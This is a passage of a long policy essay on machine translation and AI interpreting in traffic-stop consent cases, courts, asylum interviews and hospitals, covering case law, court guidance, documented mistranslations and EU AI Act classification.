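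In *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas examined a traffic stop on an interstate at about three in the morning. Trooper Ryan Wolting had pulled Cruz-Zamora over because the car's registration was suspended. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English, so Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his patrol car's laptop. Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish on the screen and answered aloud in Spanish or broken English. Wolting gave him a warning and said "Adios," but then asked more questions and learned that Cruz-Zamora was carrying $7,700 in cash.

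Wolting testified that he then typed "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car" and pointed to his own eyes and to the car. He said Cruz-Zamora replied "yeah, yeah go" and told him not to steal his money. Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

A camera recorded the conversation, but nobody kept a record of what Wolting typed or what Cruz-Zamora saw on the screen. The Spanish question in the judgment, *¿Puedo buscar el auto?*, is only what Google Translate produced when someone later entered "Can I search the car." *Buscar* usually means to look for something, and the software translated the question back as "Can I find the car." A professional interpreter testified that this was not what Wolting had meant to ask. She also counted nine times during the stop when Cruz-Zamora said he didn't understand. At another point, he seemed to repeat a question about his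 driver's license as "Do you have a driver for the license?"

Just before the apparent consent, Wolting asked Cruz-Zamora whether he understood, and he said no. Wolting typed something else, and Cruz-Zamora answered, "Ah, okay. Yeah…yeah. Go. Yes." Judge Carlos Murguia couldn't tell what question Cruz-Zamora was answering, and ruled that the government had not proved the consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given."

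Prosecutors argued that the drugs should still count as evidence because Wolting had reasonably relied on Google, and that an officer who speaks no Spanish can't check a human interpreter's work either. That is true during the stop, but a human interpreter can come to court afterward and explain their choice of words. Entering the question again months later doesn't prove what the software displayed that night. Murguia excluded the drugs. He thought an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not for permission to carry out an otherwise illegal search, especially with more reliable options available.

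### "Can I see your luggage?"

The Pennsylvania case began in December 2018, when Trooper Jeremy Hoy stopped Vismani Canales Carmenates for following a truck too closely. Judge Dubow (2021), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Vismani Canales Carmenates*, describes how the two men passed Hoy's phone back and forth and spoke into Google Translate. If either of them paused in the middle of a sentence, the app stopped recording and started translating. It left many of Carmenates's answers untranslated and shortened others into nonsense such as "a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat." (The car did contain a large toy bear, so some of the words were probably right.)

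About 12 minutes into the stop, Hoy used the app to ask whether he could "see" Carmenates's luggage. Carmenates was standing in the cold without a jacket while Hoy sat in his heated car. Carmenates said *sí*, walked to his car and took out a suitcase. Hoy pointed to a black duffel bag instead and gestured for him to open it. The bags in the car held about 39 pounds of marijuana. Carmenates testified that he thought Hoy only wanted to look at the luggage and didn't think he could say no to the gestures.

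The trial judge excluded the marijuana as evidence. A panel of the state's Superior Court reversed that decision in 2020, but the court withdrew the panel's ruling and reheard the case before nine judges. In December 2021 they agreed with the trial judge that Carmenates had not validly consented.

Their reasons concern Hoy's conduct as well as the software. Hoy admitted that the app was sometimes inaccurate, yet he didn't use the Spanish consent form in his car. He also chose the word "see" when "search" or "look inside" would have been clearer. The ambiguity was in his English, so even a perfect translation would have preserved it. An interpreter could have asked Hoy what he meant, although a strict court code would not have allowed them to reword the request on their own initiative.

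### Rulings that accepted the app

Other courts have accepted consent that police obtained with the same software. Murguia discussed a 2017 Texas ruling, *Salas Antuna*, in which an officer first asked in English while pointing to the trunk, then looked up the Spanish on Google Translate and asked "Puedo buscar?" The driver opened the trunk. The Texas judge accepted that the wording was imprecise but thought the officer had reasonably relied on it. In the Kansas case, the driver had done nothing that clearly showed he understood.

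A more recent example is *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres*, by Judge Griffin (2025), a federal appeals ruling on a stop in Kentucky. Trooper Ethan Whitlock typed short, direct questions, and the driver read them in Spanish and answered in English. When Whitlock asked to search the car, the driver nodded. The trial court believed Whitlock's testimony that the driver had followed the conversation, and the appeals court found no clear error. The ruling is unpublished, so it doesn't bind later courts.

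The two courts treated uncertainty about the translation differently. In Kansas, the missing record of the questions counted against the government, which had to prove consent. In the Kentucky case, the appeals court relied on the lack of evidence that the translation was wrong and on Whitlock's experience that Spanish speakers look confused when a translation fails. Watching for confusion is a reasonable way to detect garbled output, but it may miss a fluent mistranslation.

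Judges can also mistake a good translation for a bad one. Techdirt's *Court Says Google Translate Isn't Reliable Enough To Determine Consent* (2021) describes a federal case in Pennsylvania in which Google Translate had translated an officer's request to search a car using *registrar*, a standard Spanish verb for a police search. The judge was not convinced that the verb means "to search," because prosecutors had offered no evidence that it does. He had a better objection to the rest of the sentence, which the app had turned from a question into a statement that the officer liked to search the car. He found the consent invalid but allowed the search on other grounds.

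In the Kentucky case, the driver's lawyers submitted screenshots in which Google had translated "search" as the Spanish word for "register." If that word was *registrar*, which also means "to search," the translations the lawyers presented as mistakes were correct. Courts could avoid such confusion by having a linguist examine the exact text, if police have saved it.

### The law on court interpreters

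None of these rulings allows a machine to interpret a hearing. In US federal courts, the Court Interpreters Act of 1978 gives preference to certified interpreters in cases that the government brings. The act also lets a party ask the judge to have the interpreted proceedings recorded, which would preserve the original words.

Rule 604 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an interpreter to be qualified and to swear or affirm that they will translate truthfully. Both the statute and the rule date from the 1970s, before translation apps existed, but software probably couldn't satisfy them because it can't take an oath. A person could check the software's output and swear that it was accurate, but that person would need an interpreter's skills.

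State courts have their own standards, and some judge interpreting by its results. The Texas State Prosecuting Attorney describes an appeal in which the court asked whether the interpreting was adequate for the defendant to understand and take part, rather than whether it was the best available. The defendant had a human interpreter. A lawyer could try to defend machine interpreting under the same test, but would need evidence of what the defendant understood.

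In England and Wales, the right to an interpreter comes from case law and the European Convention on Human Rights. The appeal ruling in *R v Lee Kun* (1916) established that a defendant who doesn't understand English should normally have the evidence translated. Article 6 of the Convention gives anyone facing a criminal charge the free help of an interpreter if they can't understand or speak the court's language. The article doesn't define "interpreter", so a government might argue that software qualifies. But in *Kamasinski v. Austria* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights held that authorities may have to make sure the interpreting is adequate as well as appoint an interpreter. A court that used a machine would therefore need a way to tell how well it was working. The Council of Europe's 2026 guidelines, which also cover the United Kingdom, call for human oversight of AI in court interpreting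 but are not binding.

Canada has a more detailed test. Its constitution gives parties and witnesses the right to an interpreter, and in *R v Tran* (1994) its Supreme Court held that interpreting must be continuous, precise, impartial, competent and contemporaneous. The interpreter at Tran's trial also testified, and gave Tran only summaries of that testimony. The court ordered a new trial without requiring Tran to show that the gaps had changed the verdict. Under that standard, a machine that dropped or condensed parts of the testimony could lead to a retrial even if everything it translated was accurate.

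### The guide for state courts

*Machine Translation* (Spulak, 2025), a guide from the National Center for State Courts, gives US courts the fullest advice on using machines to translate. It covers both text and speech. The center advises courts but can't make rules for them.

| Task | Spulak's advice |
|---|---|
| Hearings and other court events | Qualified court interpreters only |
| Long conversations, or any about legal rights, procedure or someone's own case | Qualified interpreters or bilingual staff |
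| Directions inside the courthouse | A machine may be suitable, with care if a wrong answer could affect a case |
| Referrals to legal aid or other services | A machine may be suitable if people have other ways to get the referral |
| Finding out roughly what someone needs | A machine may help staff decide which language service to call |
| Forms, instructions and transcripts | A machine can write a draft for a professional legal translator to review |

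Spulak's main reason is the harm a small mistake can do. A person who receives the wrong hearing date may miss the hearing and face arrest or lose by default. Free translation software may also store confidential information and use it for training. State courts that receive federal money also have a legal duty to give people with limited English accurate information, equivalent to what English speakers get.

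The evidence on accuracy is more limited. Spulak relies partly on a 2021 study of Google's written translations of medical discharge instructions, in which accuracy ranged from 94 percent in Spanish to 55 percent in Armenian. Today's systems may do much better, and Spulak tells courts to keep re-evaluating the technology. The argument about harm would still apply to better systems, because a court can't easily undo a hearing that the defendant couldn't follow.

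She also recommends keeping a record of what people entered and what the software produced, so that a court can investigate complaints. That record was missing in Kansas. She also suggests customizing the software for legal language. Staff from the center watched a pilot in which a machine kept translating "court" as a place to play sports. This confused the public, and the court's staff couldn't see why because they didn't speak the language.

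Spulak reports that only one of the 11 states that answered a survey used machine translation, and only for English captions. The survey seems to have missed much of the machine translation in use, since courts in California had been using a translation app for years.

### What Ohio proposed and adopted

In 2025 the Ohio Supreme Court proposed letting courts use AI for some language work, to help cope with a shrinking roster of interpreters and demand that had tripled since 2014, according to WYSO (2025). According to the American Translators Association's summary, the draft would have allowed AI for basic interpreting but banned it in proceedings and wherever a person's rights were at stake. Courts could also have used AI to translate general information, such as opening hours and signs, if they disclosed its use, but they could not have used it to translate legal forms.

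The strongest objections, made in the draft's own commentary, were that AI interpreting is prone to error and breaches of privacy, and that its output "may jeopardize the litigant's constitutional or civil rights." The draft would permit AI interpreting but ban it where rights are at stake, a restriction meant to address this danger. As in a clinic, though, staff may not notice when a simple conversation becomes more complex. NAJIT, which wants a human translator to review every AI translation, also submitted comments on the proposal.

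The final rules took effect on November 13, 2025, according to Court News Ohio's *Supreme Court Adopts Changes to Court Interpreter Rules*. An advisory committee of the Supreme Court of Ohio describes the new AI rule, Rule 87, as covering the translation of "non-substantive, non-legal writings." WYSO describes it more broadly as approving AI for "non-substantive matters," so it is not entirely clear whether a clerk could use AI for a simple spoken exchange. Neither description would cover testimony or a plea. The same reform created new tiers of qualification and made it easier for interpreters registered in other states to work in Ohio, changes that will probably matter more to defendants than the AI rule.

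### Reviewed documents in Orange County

The Superior Court in Orange County, California, uses AI for written translation. Its system, the Court Application for Translation, is a customized version of Microsoft's translation software and started with Spanish and Vietnamese, the two languages in most demand there. Certified translators and interpreters check the quality, staff track errors to improve the system, and the translated documents carry disclaimers. The National Center for State Courts' *Navigating AI in court translation* reports lower costs and faster work but gives no figures for cost, speed or errors.

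This is a sensible use of the technology, but as with hospital discharge summaries, success with reviewed documents is no evidence that the same court could safely use a machine in a hearing. The court is much less careful with speech. California Rural Legal Assistance's *Language Access in California Courts* (2026), a letter from legal aid and community groups, reports that the court's small-claims web page tells people they are responsible for finding an interpreter and can ask a friend or relative.

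### Six years at California's counters

California tested live machine interpreting outside the courtroom. The Judicial Council of California says that in 2017 the state's chief justice asked officials to look into voice translation for court counters and self-help centers. The resulting app, the CA Court Translator, came into use around 2020, and at least 32 county courts used it. It shut down on April 24, 2026, according to a notice on the California Courts website *CA Courts Translator*.

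California Rural Legal Assistance and its partners obtained records of conversations through public records requests and had qualified translators check some of them. In one, a Spanish speaker wanted the final document from a DUI (driving under the influence) case, apparently as proof for an immigration application. The app's speech recognition transcribed "DUI" as *DIU hay*. *DIU* is the Spanish abbreviation for an intrauterine device, so the app correctly translated the faulty transcript for the clerk as "Yes, I have an IUD." After a second attempt also led to confusion, the clerk answered that the court had no case for this person.

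In another conversation, a clerk was telling a person facing a $700 traffic fine about a form for people who can't afford to pay. The clerk presumably mentioned asking the judge to reduce a fee, but the app recognized this as "Sting the judge to reduce a fever" and translated it literally. It also translated "no contest," a plea in which a defendant accepts punishment without admitting guilt, as *no hay competencia* ("there is no competition").

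Those errors sound strange, but others are harder to notice. A Punjabi speaker's statement "I do not have so much money" became "I have so much money," which a clerk would have no reason to doubt. A person seeking a restraining order said *tendré miedo si me hace algo*, meaning that they feared someone would hurt them. Spanish doesn't need a subject pronoun there, and the app's translation was "if you do something to me," which wrongly identified the clerk as the person they feared.

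The groups chose these examples and don't say how many conversations they read or how many went well, so the records can't provide an error rate. The latest dated example is from November 2023, but according to the groups' letter, a survey that the National Center for State Courts presented in June 2025 found weaknesses in how courts supervised the app. Courts were supposed to use it only as a last resort for short, simple exchanges. Reviewers had checked some of the Spanish conversations but none in other languages, so the Punjabi speaker's missing "not" could have gone unnoticed until the records request.

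### Counters and short hearings

The best case for limited use is that many people get very little help. One self-help center tells visitors to bring their own interpreter. In Yuba County, according to the letter, staff gave a Dari-speaking survivor of domestic violence the English forms for a restraining order and told her to complete them with Google Translate. A machine that could tell her where to find an interpreter would be an improvement, and a mistake about where an office is would usually be easy to correct.

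The groups reply that errors at the counter can make people miss court dates and filing deadlines. They want a qualified person to approve all machine output before it reaches the public. That is workable for signs and forms, but it would rule out live machine interpreting, even for simple requests such as directions to the bathroom.

Spulak's compromise seems better, but it would let staff use a machine to find out roughly what someone needs, which is risky. The person with the DUI was explaining what they needed, and the clerk gave an answer based on the mistranslation. A safer rule would let the clerk use the machine only to identify the language and the right office, then call an interpreter by telephone before discussing the case. According to the letter, court staff often fail to use telephone interpreters they already have.

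It is harder to say whether a machine should interpret at a short scheduling hearing that might otherwise be postponed. If the court only needs to set a date, the clerk could give it to the defendant in written numerals. But the judge may also deal with bail or ask the defendant to give up the right to a speedy trial, which the defendant would need to understand as well as a plea. A certified interpreter on the telephone, which the federal courts prefer for short, simple hearings, is a better solution when one is available.

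If a court does use a machine because it can't reach an interpreter, it should limit the hearing to the next court date, save the audio and the machine's output, and have an interpreter confirm the date with the defendant afterward. If the defendant doesn't appear, the court should check that record before ordering an arrest.

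## Asylum interviews: small errors and the judgment of credibility

Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee is someone with a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons such as race, religion or political opinion. Applicants often have only their own account as evidence, so the decision depends heavily on whether the official believes them. Officials tend to judge an applicant's honesty by whether the details of the account stay consistent.

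Very small interpreting errors are dangerous in asylum interviews. A doctor would rarely care whether a patient's brother or cousin drove her to the hospital, or whether it was in August or September. But if an error changes a detail like that between the first asylum interview and the second, the official may stop believing the rest of the story.

Good (2025), in *Interpretation, Translation, and Confusion in Refugee Status Determination Procedures*, describes how the United Kingdom assesses asylum claims. Good is an anthropologist who reads Tamil and has written expert reports for asylum appeals. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, first holds a screening interview to collect basic facts. A longer interview, usually months or even years later, tests the applicant's story. If officials refuse the claim, they explain why in a letter, and in most of these letters they call the story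 not credible because it is inconsistent or conflicts with information about the country. On appeal, the Home Office's representative cross-examines the applicant, mainly to find more inconsistencies.

A different interpreter usually works at each stage, and the applicant's lawyers and doctors bring in others. Good thinks that five or more have often contributed to the evidence by the time a judge hears it. Suppose an applicant gives the same ten details on five occasions, and each time there is a 1 in 100 chance that the interpretation alters a given detail. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one altered detail is

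$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 0.39$$

With a 5 in 100 chance, the result is 92 percent. These rates are invented, but they show how someone who tells exactly the same story five times can still seem to contradict themselves.

### How "uncle" became a reason for refusal

Good traces one such problem from the interview to the refusal letter. The applicant, a 14-year-old Tamil boy from Sri Lanka, was describing events that happened when he was ten.

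1. The boy used a Tamil kinship word for a man called B.
2. The interpreter translated the word as "uncle."
3. The interviewer asked for the uncle's full name and whether he was on the mother's or the father's side. The boy knew no surname and couldn't name a side.
4. In the refusal letter, the Home Office argued that he would have known these things about a real uncle, and decided that B. was an agent who had helped him leave the country.

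Tamil has no word with the same range as "uncle." The boy must have used one of three words, whose closest meanings are the father's older brother, the father's younger brother and the mother's brother. Each also covers many more distant relatives. So his word described the relationship, and the English translation lost that information. Tamils don't have surnames, and because they traditionally marry certain cousins, a relative can belong to both sides of the family. The boy had also named a different man as the agent.

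"Uncle" was a normal translation, and a machine would probably produce it too. An interpreter who saw the problem would have had little chance to explain it. In its code of conduct, the Home Office tells interpreters to stay as close to verbatim as English allows and to get the official's permission before asking an applicant to clarify anything.

Dates cause the most common inconsistencies. In one appeal that Good watched, a Tamil man said he had arrived in Colombo on September 21, but his interview record gave the month as August. Under questioning he switched to August, went back to September and finally said he must have forgotten. The Tamil month of Avani runs from mid-August to mid-September, so one interpreter could reasonably call it August and another September. Nobody in court explained this to the judge, although the man's lawyer spoke Tamil.

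Another Tamil man seemed to have added a brother to his story. Tamil has separate words for older and younger brothers, and both can also mean certain cousins, so his earlier answer may have depended on which word the interpreter used in the question. The basic Tamil word *kal* means both foot and leg, so a translated account of torture can seem inconsistent with the position of a scar when a judge compares the two.

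These are Good's reconstructions, mostly from Tamil cases, so they show how false inconsistencies can arise but not how often they do. They also suggest a possible advantage for machines, because an authority's software, if it were the same at every stage, might translate Avani the same way each time, while five interpreters might not. However, the supplier may replace the model between two interviews a year apart, and even a single model can translate the same word differently when the surrounding sentences change. The applicant's lawyer would probably still use a human interpreter for the written statement, which could then conflict with the machine's version of the interview.

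### What human interpreters change

Interpreters sometimes alter testimony to avoid giving offense or looking incompetent. Good describes research by Pöllabauer on asylum interviews in Austria. In one case, an official suspected an applicant of having learned his story from a sheet of paper, and the interpreter softened the accusation. When another applicant said, "I tell you I don't know the name of the river!", the official heard only "I don't know the name."

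One interpreter told Good about correcting applicants' grammar and then worrying that they would sound quite different at their appeals. A machine interpreter that tidies broken sentences could create the same contrast, and the official would be unable to tell how the applicant really spoke.

Interpreting also changes how people tell their stories. Interviewers ask for short answers so that the interpreter can translate everything, and an interpreter told Good that applicants then lose track and say less than they mean to. A machine that works turn by turn would have the same effect, perhaps a stronger one if it interrupted at every pause.

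Legal terms are even harder to interpret. The Home Office refused asylum to a Tamil man, whom Good calls KM, partly because his statement described one rape while a psychiatrist's report mentioned repeated rape. The statement described assaults by two soldiers. According to Good, everyday Tamil doesn't clearly separate rape from other sexual assault. Both soldiers' assaults were rape under English law, but not under Sri Lankan law, which defines rape as an act against a woman. KM won his appeal, although the judge did not accept Good as an expert on the Tamil language.

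Shehadeh, a school student in Manchester, reached similar conclusions in 2026 after collecting accounts from two immigration practitioners, a professional interpreter and a professional standards body. One practitioner described a person who gave the same account at two hearings where only the interpreter differed, but seemed coherent at one and inconsistent at the other. The interpreter Shehadeh consulted admitted that interpreters leave things out to keep up. Shehadeh also reports that the UK has no mandatory accreditation for asylum interpreters, so an agency can send someone with no qualification. Four sources can't establish how common these problems are, but their accounts fit Good's much longer experience.

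Human interpreters already distort some testimony, but a machine might not do better, particularly since many applicants speak languages in which software has had little training.

### The machine translation cases

Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) describes the best-known machine error in an asylum claim. A Pashto-speaking woman had told US interviewers that she went through an event alone, but her written application seemed to mention other people. A judge rejected her claim because of the difference. Uma Mirkhail, who translates Afghan languages for the nonprofit Respond Crisis Translation, reviewed the documents in 2020 and found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we" in the written statement, a mistake that someone reading only the English could not have detected.

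People have retold the story many times, which can make it look like several cases. On PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023), an anonymous translator described what seems to be the same claim, but gave the language as Dari instead of Pashto. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has repeated it without adding evidence. None of these accounts names the court or the software, so an outsider can't check the file.

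A second case comes from Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions*. A survivor of domestic violence described abuse by *mi jefe*, which literally means "my boss" but is also a common way to refer to one's father. The machine translated it as "my boss," and US authorities at first denied the claim. Respond reports that its translators later helped win both this case and the Afghan woman's. Respond doesn't specify whether the applicant spoke or wrote the words.

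In September 2023 the news site Context reported an estimate passed on by Ariel Koren, the founder of Respond. One translator had estimated that 40 percent of their Afghan asylum cases had run into problems because of machine translation. In the Rest of World article, Muhammed Yaseen of Respond's Afghan team predicted that relying on machines would make at least 40 percent of decisions on refugees' applications incorrect. The first figure is one person's recollection of past cases and the second is a forecast, so neither is an error rate for the asylum system.

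All of this evidence comes from 2023 or earlier and from a group that refuses to use machine translation, and most of it concerns written forms. People go to Respond for help with translation, so its cases probably include more bad translations than average. But many errors may never be noticed. Gabriel Nicholas of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Context that mistakes easily go uncaught because the applicant speaks only one language. The cases are good evidence that one wrong word can cause a claim to fail, but not of how often this happens.

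### What newer evidence adds

Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* describes a more systematic test that the group carried out in 2025 with Taraaz, a nonprofit that studies the effects of technology on human rights. Eight linguists made 655 evaluations of three AI models' answers to questions refugees might ask. The answers in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish were less accurate than those in English, with the largest gaps in Sorani and Pashto. One Farsi answer advised a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy.

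The test covered written advice from chatbots, so it can't show how well the models would interpret an interview, but it is relevant to whether software could check a machine interpreter's work. The researchers also had a Gemini model judge the answers, and it found problems of tone and empathy in 159 cases, compared with 241 for the linguists. The linguists often marked answers "unsure" when judging fairness, but the model never did.

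Browning (2026), in a US law review, warns that faulty AI translations can affect asylum claims and deportation proceedings. But no published study seems to have measured machine interpreting in live asylum interviews or compared it with human interpreters on the same testimony. The closest evidence is a medical test by Feinberg and colleagues, in which Google Translate did badly in Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili. That is worrying for asylum applicants who speak those languages. A medical test may also miss errors that matter in asylum interviews, since a change from "cousin" to "brother" might not count as clinically significant.

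A better test would use actors who tell the same invented story at several interviews, some with a machine and some with different human interpreters. Experienced asylum officials could then compare the English records and list every inconsistency. Because the actors would follow a script, any inconsistency in the substance would come from the interpreting.

### A witness letter translated with ChatGPT

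A British tribunal dealt with AI translation in an asylum appeal, *AA v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, on October 5, 2026 (Lee, 2026, *AA v SOSHD*). A witness called YR had written a letter saying that he had known the applicant in Egypt and that the applicant was a member of the Muslim Brotherhood.

At the hearing, YR first told Judge CJ Williams that he had written the letter with someone's help and that his daughter had translated it. The judge then noticed an odd sentence at the end, a chatbot's leftover offer to adapt the text to "a formal affidavit format." When the judge asked about AI, YR said that he had written the letter in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it, and asked his daughter to compare the two versions.

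The judge thought it unfortunate that the tribunal had to notice this because the applicant's solicitors, who had filed the letter, had not. Because a person had been involved, Mr Lack, who appears to have represented the Home Office, did not argue that the translation made the letter less reliable. He argued that YR had gone further than the applicant himself in describing the applicant's political role.

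The tribunal therefore never had to decide how much weight a machine-translated statement deserves. The case also concerned a letter, which someone who knew both languages could check before the hearing. In a live interview, nobody would have had time to check the translation as YR's daughter did. The judge discovered that software had been used only because it left an obvious trace. A translation with a serious mistake but no such trace would have attracted no attention.

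### What asylum rules require of an interpreter

According to the handbook of UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, applicants should have the services of "a competent interpreter." Good points out that such rules explain little about what competence means. The EU's 2013 directive on asylum procedures was slightly more specific. It required an interpreter who could ensure "appropriate communication" between the applicant and the interviewer and, if possible, one of the same sex if the applicant asked.

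An authority could argue that software ensures appropriate communication. The argument is weak under the directive, because a request for an interpreter of the same sex makes sense only if the interpreter is a person. It might be stronger under a rule that required only appropriate communication.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1348* (2024) replaced the directive with a common procedure but kept the right to an interpreter. It has applied since June 12, 2026. Johari (2026), a law lecturer writing for the Refugee Law Initiative, notes that the regulation contains safeguards for hearings but no duty to verify AI-generated content. An authority that introduced a machine interpreter would have to show that the system met rules written with people in mind, but the regulation sets no accuracy test for such systems.

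Courts have sometimes insisted on a proper interpreter. The EUAA, the EU's asylum agency, describes a Belgian case in which an applicant had only a nephew interpreting by telephone, and the court found that the authorities should not have used the accelerated procedure. A lawyer could make a similar argument about an interview interpreted only by a phone app. The EUAA's *Ten Essential Rules for Interpretation in the Asylum Procedure* tells interpreters to leave nothing out, add nothing and flag any obstacle to understanding, but current software is bad at flagging such obstacles.

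The UK's Immigration Rules use nearly the same words as the old EU directive. In November 2025 Baroness Coussins, a member of the House of Lords, moved an amendment to change "an interpreter" to "a qualified, professional interpreter," as Hansard's *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Bill Debate* (2025) records. She presumably wanted to raise the standard of human interpreters, but the new wording would also have made it much harder to use a machine.

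### What asylum authorities use

Most known official uses of this technology come before or after the interview. In 2023 the Home Office replaced some interviews with questionnaires to reduce its backlog. Applicants had to answer in English within 20 working days, and those who couldn't write English had to rely on machine translation or on whoever could help them. Machine translation errors could therefore enter Home Office files even if the department used no translation software itself.

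The Home Office also has an AI tool that summarizes asylum cases for officials. Johari cites the department's own evaluation, from April 2025, in which 9 percent of summaries were inaccurate or left information out. The summaries don't cite the passages they are based on, so an official can't easily check a doubtful detail. If a machine had also interpreted the interview, a mistake in the applicant's account could come from either system, and the summary would make the mistake harder to find.

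According to EUAA (2024), Finland's immigration service has been studying software that turns interviews into written minutes, partly so that people can clarify points during the interview. This use is closer to live interpreting, though the Czech proposal for a certified device would go much further.

It is hard to establish whether US agencies use machine translation in asylum interviews. *Machine Translation at the Border*, a summary of reporting by the Guardian, states that the Department of Homeland Security promised human translators to asylum seekers with limited English but did not always provide them. According to Rest of World, ProPublica reported in 2019 that immigration officers had been told to use Google Translate to check applicants' social media. Several large language companies with federal immigration contracts also advertise machine translation, but that doesn't prove that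 the agencies use it in interviews.

Border officials also relied on an app called CBP One. Leila Lorenzo of Respond told PBS in 2023 that the app worked only in English, Spanish and, in some cases, Haitian Creole, and that her organization had received reports of mistranslated Creole. Such errors could confuse someone trying to start the process, but the app did not interpret asylum interviews.

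### Is a machine interpreter "high-risk" in the EU?

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to meet standards for risk management, training data and human oversight. It classes systems intended to help authorities examine asylum applications as high-risk. A machine that interprets the interview seems to qualify, since the official would base the decision largely on its output.

However, the act makes an exception for systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, or a preparatory one, and so don't materially influence the decision. Recital 53, part of the act's explanatory preamble, gives "translation of initial documents" as an example of a preparatory task. That could cover a birth certificate submitted with the claim. The phrase doesn't fit an interview well, because the official gathers the main evidence there by asking questions.

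The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, extend the exception further. Their examples of preparatory work include transcribing asylum interviews, translating the transcripts and writing neutral summaries. A system loses the exemption if it adds anything the applicant didn't say, assesses credibility or links the statements to the law. The asylum examples don't mention live interpreting.

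An authority can have someone compare a translated transcript with the original before an official relies on it, but a live translation affects what the official asks next. If the machine turns "I" into "we," the official may ask who else was there. The applicant's puzzled answer then becomes evidence too, and correcting the pronoun later won't recover the questions the official would otherwise have asked.

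The Commission's reasoning supports treating live interpreting as high-risk. It reads the exceptions narrowly and limits preparatory tasks to those that come before the assessment. It also counts analyzing the content of an interview as part of examining a claim if the analysis is relevant to the decision. An official's presence wouldn't change the classification, because the Commission classifies a system by its purpose, and a provider can't avoid the high-risk category just by requiring human involvement.

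Hallucinations make the draft guidelines harder to apply. The classification depends on intended purpose, and no vendor intends its product to invent statements, so a vendor could argue that an accidental addition doesn't remove the exemption. An applicant would reply that the invented sentence does the same damage regardless of intent. The Commission could settle this by naming live interpreting in the final guidelines, though they would not be binding law. It planned to adopt them by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company.

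Extra features could also change whether a machine interpreter counts as high-risk. The Commission's list of high-risk systems includes software that analyzes recorded speech to suggest an applicant's likely country or region of origin. A machine interpreter may need to identify a dialect to translate it, but telling the official where the applicant probably came from would be a quite different function.

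The makers of free apps don't design them for asylum interviews, so they may have none of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. The law firm DLA Piper explains in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) that someone who puts a general-purpose tool to a high-risk use may take on the provider's duties. An asylum authority whose officials used a phone app could then be responsible for training data it has never seen.

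None of these duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them for asylum systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. The new asylum procedure will therefore operate without them for almost 18 months.

Johari argues that authorities must still keep an accurate record, because they can't respect the ban on returning refugees to persecution if they don't know what an applicant said. This strong argument applies to a bad human interpreter as much as to a machine. But the European human rights rulings that Johari relies on concern wider failures of asylum procedures and remedies, so an applicant would have to persuade a court to extend them to translation software. The applicant would also have to show what the software got wrong, which may be impossible unless the authority recorded the original speech.

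## What people must be told and whether they may refuse

An asylum applicant, patient or witness who doesn't know that a machine interpreted for them has no reason to ask for the recording or question the translation. Before software interprets for someone, they need to know that it is a machine, how well it works in their language, who will receive their words, and how to get a human interpreter instead.

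The SAFE-AI Task Force lists transparency, privacy and the user's autonomy among its principles for AI interpreting. Few people would object to these, but it is hard to explain a machine to someone who can't understand the explanation without it, and to make sure that they can refuse it without serious consequences.

### What the notice should contain

A notice for a Burmese-speaking patient might read:

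> A computer program, not a person, will translate what you and the doctor say. It makes mistakes. In a test in Burmese, it made a serious mistake in 8 of 14 medical explanations. A company will receive your voice and keep it for 30 days. You can have a human interpreter for free, now or later. The wait is about ten minutes. You can ask for one by pointing to the picture of the person.

The test result is what Feinberg and colleagues found for Google Translate, and the other details are invented. The notice takes about half a minute to read aloud.

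The sentence about accuracy is the hardest to write honestly, because the hospital will have no accuracy figure for many languages and dialects. In those cases, the hospital should tell the patient that nobody has tested the machine in their language.

In its July guidelines on the EU AI Act's transparency duty, the European Commission (2026) recommends a spoken statement at the start of a voice conversation, with reminders in longer ones where appropriate. A warning tone isn't enough by itself, and neither is a vague word like "assistant" or a line in the terms and conditions. The Commission warns of "banner blindness," in which people stop noticing messages they see too often. A visitor asking the way to radiology only needs to hear that a machine is translating. In an emergency, staff could also start with that sentence and explain the rest once the patient is stable.

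### When the machine translates its own warning

A hospital that uses interpreting software to deliver the notice is relying on the system the notice warns about. If the software translates poorly into Burmese, it will probably translate the warning poorly too, and the patient might hear that the company will not keep a recording of their voice when the notice says it will.

The machine can also get the patient's answer wrong. A Spanish speaker who says *No quiero la máquina* ("I don't want the machine") would seem to accept it if the speech recognizer dropped the first word. In the Kansas traffic stop, prosecutors couldn't prove what the driver had agreed to through Google Translate. A hospital that obtained consent this way would have the same problem proving what the patient had agreed to.

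The notice is almost identical every time, so staff can prepare it in advance. Haynes puts the price of professional document translation at about 10 to 30 cents a word. At the top price, an 80-word notice would cost $24 per language, or $1,200 for 50 languages, before any minimum charges. A hospital pays the same amount for roughly 4 to 10 hours of telephone interpreting. A second translator should check each version, and staff can show details that change, such as the waiting time, as numerals.

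Some patients can't read, so the hospital also needs the explanation recorded by a native speaker of each variety. Pictures help less with the explanation, because a drawing can show a phone and a person but not that a company will keep a recording. They work better for the answer, because a patient can refuse the machine by pointing to the person, without having to speak through it.

Prepared notices will still miss some people. In its *Checklist*, the language company MasterWord tells US health organizations to provide notices of patients' rights in the 15 languages most common in their community. Notices about machine interpreting in a similar list of languages would leave out speakers of rare languages, for whom the software tends to be worst. An interpreter could explain the machine to them by telephone. The US rule on adult relatives who interpret is a good model, since the patient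 has to ask for the relative in private with a qualified interpreter present.

An interpreter phoned to explain machine interpretation to a patient could also interpret the consultation. The call makes more sense at the start of a hospital stay, when one explanation could cover a week of short exchanges with nurses.

### Recordings and voice data

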